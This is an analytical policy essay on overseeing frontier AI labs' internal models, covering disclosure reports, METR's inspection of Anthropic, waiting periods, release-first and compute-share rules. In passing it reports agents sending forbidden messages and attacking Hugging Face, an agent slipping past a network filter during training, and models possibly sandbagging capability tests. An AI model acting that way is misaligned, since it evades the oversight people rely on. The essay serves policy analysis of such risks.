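Governments learn about an unreleased model mainly from what its developer writes down. One way to improve on this is to let companies train and use what they like but require them to show outsiders what they are doing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants something like this for now. It thinks nobody yet knows how dangerous automating AI research will be, so it looks for measures that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, is more worried about secrecy. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), published on the center's site, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

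### What would outsiders need to know?

To judge the risk, outsiders would need to know what a company's internal models can do, how it uses them in research, what safeguards it applies, what has gone wrong, and how fast the models are improving. SB 53 lets companies decide almost entirely what to include in their internal-use summaries. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They ask, for example, how long internal models usually work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and which uses the company forbids, such as letting a model change its own weights.

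They think a company should answer four of the questions first, because the answers would be useful and cheap to provide:

- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones in areas that matter, such as cyberattack?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what does it plan to do if it sees them?
- What proportion of the changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

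The last question may be the most revealing. If the proportion fell from 90% to 20% in a year, an official would learn a lot about how far automation had gone, regardless of benchmark results. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may want to give this figure only to regulators, since a low one would look bad.

They recommend a short public report, with fuller versions for independent evaluators such as METR and for regulators such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. They prefer a separate report to a new chapter in the system card, because system cards come out only with releases and could miss research unrelated to the released model.

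IFP would have companies publish how fast the models are improving and what has gone wrong, neither of which the four priority questions cover. IFP's much longer list includes a breakdown of how much progress comes from computing power, data and better algorithms, and a comparison of the computing power used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments.

IFP would let companies choose whether to publish most of these research figures. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. This would spare companies a lot of paperwork, but a company with alarming figures would have the most reason to withhold them.

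A 90-day schedule is also slow compared with the events of 2026. OpenAI's staff had noticed their agents' forbidden messages by 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If reports were due every 90 days, there would have been about an even chance of one falling in that interval. The duty to report significant changes sooner might not have helped, because it depends on somebody at the company realising that a change is significant.

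Mandatory incident reports would suit such cases better, provided the definition of an incident included warning signs. Two bills in Congress would extend incident reporting to internal models. IFP says the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give companies 72 hours to report a critical incident and require them to state whether it involved internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. The Commerce Department would then have to notify congressional leaders of serious incidents, according to De Mooy. Mackenzie Arnold is the LawAI lawyer who doubted that state law covered the Hugging Face attack. In a statement LawAI published, he argues that voluntary company reports have proved insufficient and that mandatory reporting should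 come with the ability to investigate.

### Reports, inspectors and whistleblowers

| Channel | What it can detect | What it can miss | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Risks the company has recognised | Anything the company overlooks, plays down or doesn't have to mention | Officials; the public gets a summary at most |
| Inspectors inside the company | Faults the staff missed, and claims that don't match the records | Matters outside the agreed scope, and anything that happens after they leave | The inspectors and the company; the public gets what the company lets them publish |
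| Whistleblowers | Concealment, broken rules and ignored warnings | Problems that no employee notices or dares to report | Usually a manager or an authority; the public only if somebody takes the matter further |

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily check company reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. Even so, a company can give readers the wrong impression without writing anything false. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup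 might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

Only somebody who had read both versions could point out the difference, which is a good reason to have inspectors. METR had already done similar work that year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, commented on what the company had cut from the public version, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. These mixed verdicts are some evidence that METR can criticise a company that gives it access.

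Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from inspectors. Tech Policy Press published a transcript of a Senate hearing with former staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. One senator recalled Sam Altman assuring him in person that OpenAI would have safeguards, and said he wanted to hear from people who had seen how the companies really dealt with safety.

The law protects whistleblowers only in some circumstances. IFP notes that SB 53 could cover an employee who reasonably believes that automated research is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. An employee who knows only that the company's research has doubled in speed may not hold such a belief, and so may not be protected, even though the public would want to know. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 that IFP supports, would also cover disclosures about security vulnerabilities and dangers to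 public health, public safety or national security, but it might still not cover disclosures about the pace of research.

Employees can also speak out together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The letter claimed that the companies were close to full automation but, as IFP points out, gave no specific justification. Staff can tell the public they are worried, but much of the evidence is confidential and belongs to their employers. There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers in future, because a company that automates its research needs fewer people who understand what is going on.

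### What METR saw and what the public got

METR's study of Anthropic in late 2026 is the best test of inspection so far. Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for. According to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, the material included measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, records of which employees had contributed to which advances, spending on AI agents over time, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews.

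The public learned a lot from METR's study. In August, according to IFP, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, but METR, using data from inside one company, found a large one. It also disclosed the existence of three unreleased models under codenames. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic used different codenames internally. The disclosure came fairly late, about four months after Anthropic had finished training the first model.

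In return for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the report's findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic left the main conclusions about risk alone but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

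The public therefore depends heavily on METR's judgment, as METR complained in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. This is a bigger problem than it would be for a simple measurement because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they can't see it.

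Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the report and the company's safety policy. In its official review, METR more cautiously called it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold. The two judgments concern different dates, so they don't necessarily conflict, but outsiders can't check either against the evidence.

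### Is the secrecy justified?

Sam McCandlish defended the cuts on the day METR published. He said the information was commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He called the decision a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

The risk of helping other developers is a strong argument for hiding methods. If part of the acceleration came from a new training technique, a rival that read about it could copy it within months. The argument is much weaker for hiding evidence of how large an effect is, because that evidence needn't reveal how to produce the effect. IFP believes the leading companies already understand most of the general technical figures, so publishing them would help nobody catch up, though it agrees that some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs should stay private.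 Outsiders can't tell how much of what Anthropic removed described methods and how much only showed the size of an effect.

Anthropic also had other reasons for discretion, as it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month in what could be the largest such sale ever. A company in this position should not be the only judge of what the public may read, even if McCandlish is right about the roadmap.

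Someone other than a competitor could read the full METR report. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. He backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks it should ask for the full report and everything else the company knows. Elected officials would then see the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Alternatively, a law could let a regulator decide which redactions to allow.

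Either remedy could make companies less willing to invite inspectors. Anthropic volunteered for METR's study and received a week of headlines about how fast it was moving, while competitors that had not opened their records to a similar study avoided the embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues raise a related worry, that a company under pressure to publish may avoid examining its own practices too closely. Some secrecy may be needed to keep voluntary inspection going. Companies would have less room to bargain over redactions if the law made inspection compulsory for every large developer.

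### Evaluators who stay

METR's inspectors left Anthropic at the end of October, and the company's models have presumably kept changing since. An *embedded evaluator* is an independent expert who stays inside the company and works there with access similar to an employee's. This evaluator could notice a new use of a model when it begins instead of reading about it months later.

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding such evaluators in the leading companies and named METR as a suitable organisation. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman pledged to match this commitment at OpenAI.

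By early December there was little public sign that either company had carried out its promise. The year's two most thorough inspections, METR's study of Anthropic and the six-day investigation at OpenAI, don't count as fulfilling the promises because both began before them. McCandlish wrote in November that the Anthropic study was separate from the commitment. He called it a good illustration of why evaluators were worth having, but didn't name an embedded evaluator or say when one would start.

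He also didn't mention the terms of the arrangement, and much of its value depends on them. If the company can redact whatever the evaluators write, they will inform the public no better than METR did. An evaluator who stays for years may also start to think like the company's staff, or hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement.

IFP suggests placing government staff from CAISI inside the companies instead, and wants to expand CAISI to at least 184 people and $84 million a year. These officials would depend less on a company's goodwill, and CAISI would have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. But the government might not share what they learned with anyone outside it.

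The White House's secret framework for testing new models already works this way. Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy in part, arguing that nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe and that the real purpose of the tests is to give the government a head start. Some of what the government learns could help it attack other countries' computers, and it would want to keep that secret. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it also means the government may want to use the model it is supposed to be checking. Citizens who rely on officials to oversee the companies would have no way to check how those officials do it.

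### Knowledge without the power to act

The main objection to this approach is that an outsider who knows about a dangerous project can't necessarily stop it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, raised this objection in May, when officials were considering a government review of models before release that might not block anything. She argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also doubted that enough independent reviewers exist, since private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry.

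Her objection applies even more clearly to METR's study. METR warned that Anthropic's research might accelerate further, but it had no power to slow the research and didn't have the final say over its own report.

Information alone can be enough when a company wants to fix the problem. Charnock and colleagues describe how British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and how both companies then strengthened them. Neither had to give up anything important to do this.

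Slowing research is different because the company may lose its lead. Less than four weeks after METR's report, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. The report may have contributed to the decision, but Amodei had been calling for slower development since September, before METR finished its work. Public knowledge may have made a voluntary restriction more likely, but Anthropic still decided how long it would last.

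Governments that know enough about a danger can sometimes act on it with powers they already have. Fable 5 was withdrawn very quickly after a danger was reported, and this took no new AI law. But if Anthropic's later tests were right, the reported danger was no greater than that of models already on sale, and better disclosure might have led to a narrower order or none.

Officials must also be able to use what they learn. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos, and could not communicate with other agencies. The administration had hired a new head for the centre, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. Sending more reports to an agency in that condition would have achieved very little.

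IFP therefore wants CAISI to prepare guidelines before a crisis, with thresholds for unacceptable risk and plans for how to respond when a company crosses them. But it does not ask the government or the companies to commit to following the guidelines, because it doesn't think the present evidence justifies that. This means a company could truthfully report that it had crossed a threshold and still carry on.

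The Brennan Center's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) argues that the government must examine the systemic failures behind such incidents as a step towards meaningful regulation. This is probably the best answer to the objection, since legislators who don't know what companies do in private can hardly write good laws about it. But making laws takes time. In the earlier example, outsiders had at most 4.2 months to respond at Anthropic's recent pace. If a quarterly report revealed the alarming model three months late, they would have at most a little over a month left. Congress is very unlikely to investigate, draft and pass a law in that time, so the warning would mainly help somebody who already had the authority to act on it.

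## What rules could limit internal use or development directly?

An official who learns of a dangerous model a month in advance can do little unless a rule is already in force. In the second half of 2026, several people proposed such rules. Some would delay the use of a new model in research, while others would limit the chips a company uses for research or the risk it may take. All are still proposals, except the short delay Anthropic has imposed on itself.

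### The calls to slow down

In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that called for "technical and governance tools" to let governments slow automated AI development later if they needed to, but not for a slowdown yet. IFP complains that "pacing" could mean many different policies, and suggests a conditional version. Policymakers would specify in advance which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. Under this policy, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

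In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei already thought that regulation more aggressive than compulsory testing might be necessary later. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a personal forecast, and the agents in the July attack were a long way from doing this.

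Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law to cooperate on safety. He also prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

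Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Few of the rules that follow would give researchers that much time.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the feedback loop and give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic's 14-day version exempts safety work.

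A law could count time from the day a company files a model's fingerprint with an auditor. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. A company could therefore prove which model it had finished, and by what date, without handing over the model. The auditor would check the fingerprints of models in use for research against a register of fingerprints and filing dates, and would not have to judge whether a model was safe.

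Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint. If every change restarted the waiting period, a company that adjusts its weights almost weekly could never use its newest model for research. But if small changes didn't restart it, a company could file an early, weak version and keep training during the waiting period. The rule would need to limit how much a model may improve after filing, and somebody would have to test whether models stay within that limit. The auditor would also need access to the company's computers, because the register would not show a model the company never filed.

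Even a wait that nobody evaded might achieve little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, well short of Amodei's year or two. Research continues during the wait with the company's previous model, which is only slightly worse. A wait of $w$ days costs roughly

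$$L = w \times \left(1 - \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

days of research at the new model's pace, where each $s$ is the number of times faster research goes with that model than without AI. Suppose the new model doubles the pace and the old one multiplied it by 1.6. A 60-day wait then costs 12 days. The loss recurs with each generation, so the total delay can exceed the length of one wait.

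Gould and Bostock's figures come from a single forecasting model and would change under other assumptions about the speed of AI progress. Their explanation is more dependable than the figures because it holds whenever a company's previous model is nearly as good as its newest.

Critics of Amodei's plan want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's promise to slowing down to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the capabilities he fears, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. Amodei presents his principles for legislation as a minimum, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practice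 Anthropic hopes to inspire "woefully inadequate".

A short wait can help inspection even if it barely slows anything. Testers can look for many more problems in two weeks than in the 24 hours Anthropic spent reviewing Mythos Preview before giving its staff wide access.

### Release before research

Brinton, who estimated the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. He argues that this rule is clear, would not ruin the companies financially and would let America keep its lead over China. He concedes that it would not slow development enough by itself.

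Two days after Amodei's second essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel combined the two ideas in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). He proposes that no company may use a model to help build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. He wants the rule to cover the whole industry, and expects it to help companies find and correct faults in their models' goals.

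A regulator could easily check whether a company had released a model, but would need auditors or whistleblowers to learn which models the company's engineers were using. A company might also comply in name only, by charging a price almost nobody would pay or by selling a restricted version while its engineers used the full one. Fable 5 went on sale with safeguards against frontier model development, which is work a company would want its own copy to do. A legislature would have to decide whether such a release counts. Accepting it would let the public see less than the researchers use, while rejecting it would make a company remove useful safeguards from the public version before doing research with the model.

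### Four rules applied to one model

Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0. The model is ready for internal use on day 10 and, after any tests the law requires, for public release on day 120. The company uses and releases it as soon as the rules allow, and each waiting period starts on day 0.

| Rule | First use in research | Public release | How long research use precedes public use |
|---|---|---|---|
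| Release gate | Day 10 | Day 120 | 110 days |
| 30-day internal wait | Day 30 | Day 120 | 90 days |
| Release-first rule | Day 120 | Day 120 | No time |
| Nine-month age rule | About day 274 | Day 120 | The public is 154 days ahead |

The 30-day wait shortens the gap by only 20 days, because the company needed the first ten to prepare the model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would shorten it by four days. METR estimates that Anthropic has recently gained 28.5 points a year on its own capability index. At that pace, the gap is 8.6 points under the release gate and 7 points under the 30-day wait. Patel's version of the release-first rule would let research begin on day 210, 90 days after the public got the model.

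These gaps apply only to research. The rules as described here would let engineers use the model from day 10 to fix the company's security or write its marketing, so the company's best internal model could remain ahead of its best public one even under the release-first rule. But the rules would stop the model from speeding up the development of its successor.

The release-first and nine-month rules differ most in how they would affect the company's decisions about release. Under the nine-month rule, the company could wait until day 274 without releasing the model and then use it for research that the public never sees. The release-first rule requires the company to release the model before using it for research, but this also gives the company a reason to release it quickly. If the company releases the model on day 60, its researchers can start using it that day. Under the nine-month rule,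 an early release wouldn't let them start any sooner.

### When a release-first rule backfires

Under a release-first rule, a company that expects a new model to greatly speed up its research may cut its tests short or leave its safeguards unfinished so that it can start using the model internally. Attackers would then get a dangerous model sooner. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it becomes better at detecting misuse. A release-first rule would also keep those models out of Anthropic's own research, which would put it under more pressure to end the hold early.

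Supporters reply that a company could still hold a model back for as long as it likes, provided its researchers wait to use it too. Their reason, stated in Brinton's title, is that a model that isn't safe for the public isn't safe for AI research either. *Beware delaying public deployment* also supports releasing the most capable models before using them for AI research. It adds that a model too risky to use anywhere may be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

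Brinton's principle is too broad when the risk is misuse. A model that can explain how to build a virus may be dangerous if strangers can use it, but harmless when it writes code under supervision. For such a model, the rule would either delay harmless research or encourage a dangerous release.

If a company's researchers could use only released models, requiring an independent test before release would remove most of the incentive to rush the release. The company could not give its researchers access by releasing an unsafe model, and any delay in release would hold up its research for just as long. Together, the two rules would answer the main complaint about release gates, which is that private research continues while the public waits. They would also give the testers power over the company's research.

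### Older models, fewer chips or less risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers four options, roughly in order of difficulty. The group wrote them in about a week and calls them tentative.

Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use their chips only to run models for outside customers and to leave the rest idle, so that no frontier training could take place. A company could still generate training data in advance to use after the pause, and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until a rule that permits some training is ready.

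Its next option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the figures. A company could get around the rule by paying a "customer" to generate training data with its model and send it back, or by training on records of real customers' activity. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to catch violations if penalties were harsh enough.

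The government would also measure internal models on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and raise the minimum shares if progress stayed too fast. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on research tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI reviewers search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

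A fixed share causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. The group would prefer the delay to come later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research. The nine-month rule, its alternative to the minimum shares, comes closer to this. Companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. If AI hardly speeds up research, a nine-month-old model is almost as useful as a new one, so the rule has little effect. The rule slows research much more when AI is improving quickly and the old model is far behind. For example, if the newest model made research 1.7 times as fast and one from nine months ago made it 1.2 times as fast, the rule would cut the pace by about 30%. People who doubt that AI research will run out of control could accept the rule because, if they are right, it will have little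 effect.

Auditors would have to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn to do this, but a company could describe research as product engineering, or pick up research ideas from a new model while supposedly testing it. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop these exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

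Its most ambitious option limits risk itself. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The company would have to keep their weighted average below a ceiling, for example 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be

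$$1 - 0.99^{54} \approx 42\%$$

That is close to the 40% risk that a law would tolerate in the group's own example, which assumes that America acts alone and wants to stay ahead of China, and that unrestricted development carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Other industries are held to far stricter limits than 40%. The group itself draws the comparison with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

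A risk ceiling would reward precautions that a limit on chips would not, such as choosing a slower design whose reasoning people can follow, or withdrawing a model caught trying to influence its successor. But nobody knows how to measure the risk nearly as precisely as a ceiling would require. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could estimate only that the company was progressing between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before. Assessors trying to distinguish a monthly risk of 0.8% from one of 1.2% would mostly be guessing, and companies would press them for low estimates.

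The group is confident that strong restrictions should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong restrictions would already be worthwhile, but they all want to try moderate ones now so that people learn how to run them.

### The voluntary pauses of 2026

Companies have already stopped training and internal use for short periods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week halt in August to part of the training of its latest models, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, the Press Trust of India reported, said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with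 testing and any use involving tools.

Anthropic postponed the start of a training run. The Straits Times reports that it also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day he announced this.

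These decisions show that a frontier company can stop, but they are weaker evidence that it would obey a rule it disliked. OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to pause, what the pause covered and when it would end, and the public knows about the pauses mainly because the companies announced them. During a delay to one training run, researchers can also use existing models to prepare the next, so a six-week delay may set progress back by much less than six weeks.

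Other companies did not stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Nobody has yet seen a company keep its best model out of research for nine months, or hold back while a rival was about to overtake it. Business Today, citing Axios, reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies should stop training new models altogether.

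### Would China overtake?

Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If America alone slowed down, Chinese companies might take the lead with models that American rules didn't cover.

The usual reply is that Chinese companies advance quickly partly because they follow American ones. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, they train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes benefit from theft. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research automation would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

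The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by 4 to 8 months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America halted completely. America could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The group points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a foreign state, so a faster race might give China a stronger model to steal. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* argues similarly that a permanent race would probably lead to disaster if China can copy or steal every major breakthrough.

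These replies justify a slowdown of months. They give less support to one of several years, which the AI Futures Project thinks would require an international agreement. They also depend on American officials being able to tell when the lead is about to disappear and lifting the restrictions in time.

Foreign competition is a particular problem for rules that give the public access to a model before the company's own researchers. In the worked example, the nine-month rule would let a Chinese company use the American model for research from day 120, while the engineers who built it would have to wait until day 274. The American company could block customers from doing frontier AI research, as Anthropic has tried to do, but the rule would then depend on how well those blocks worked. The ordinary release gate handles foreign competition better than the rules meant to replace it. ChinaTalk expects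 delayed public releases to preserve the American lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

### Safety work, delayed benefits and abuse of power

Most of these proposals would treat safety research more leniently, but it is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model a better product. A company understands its own research far better than a regulator does, and has an incentive to call it safety work.

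The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish what they do with their safety computing power, including the code. A company that used it to improve its products would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. However, the company might keep its best code out of the published experiments, making them less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve some exceptions, and raise the share only if the research proved useful. Amodei's wait exempts safety work altogether, which is easier to write into law but also easier to exploit.

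Slower development could also delay benefits such as economic growth and new cures, as IFP warns. Amodei feels this concern personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Defenders of the rules answer that people could keep using existing models and that chips withdrawn from research could serve more of them. This is a good answer for a delay of a few months, but it doesn't help a patient whose treatment only a later model would have found, and the harm grows with every month of delay. IFP still thinks some preparation is worthwhile, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

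Some critics fear the regulator more than the AI. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who complains that Amodei writes pages about how to align AI but nothing about how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety, but that companies facing cheaper rivals also have a commercial interest in regulation.

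A wait that applies only to models at the frontier would do little to protect the leaders, since it holds them back more than a company still catching up. How easily officials could abuse a rule depends on how much it leaves to their judgement. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on computing power in this respect, because the same percentage applies to every frontier company and an auditor can prove a violation. It considers its own risk ceiling the easiest option to abuse, since nobody could prove that an assessor's estimate was biased. Amodei's proposal falls in between. The period of 60 to 90 days would be the same for everyone, but an agency could extend it, and a hostile government might do so only for companies it disliked.

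The government can treat companies this way without any new rule. It forced Fable 5 off the market with a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the danger. If the government published a fixed number of days in advance, a company would at least know what it had to do and when it could continue.
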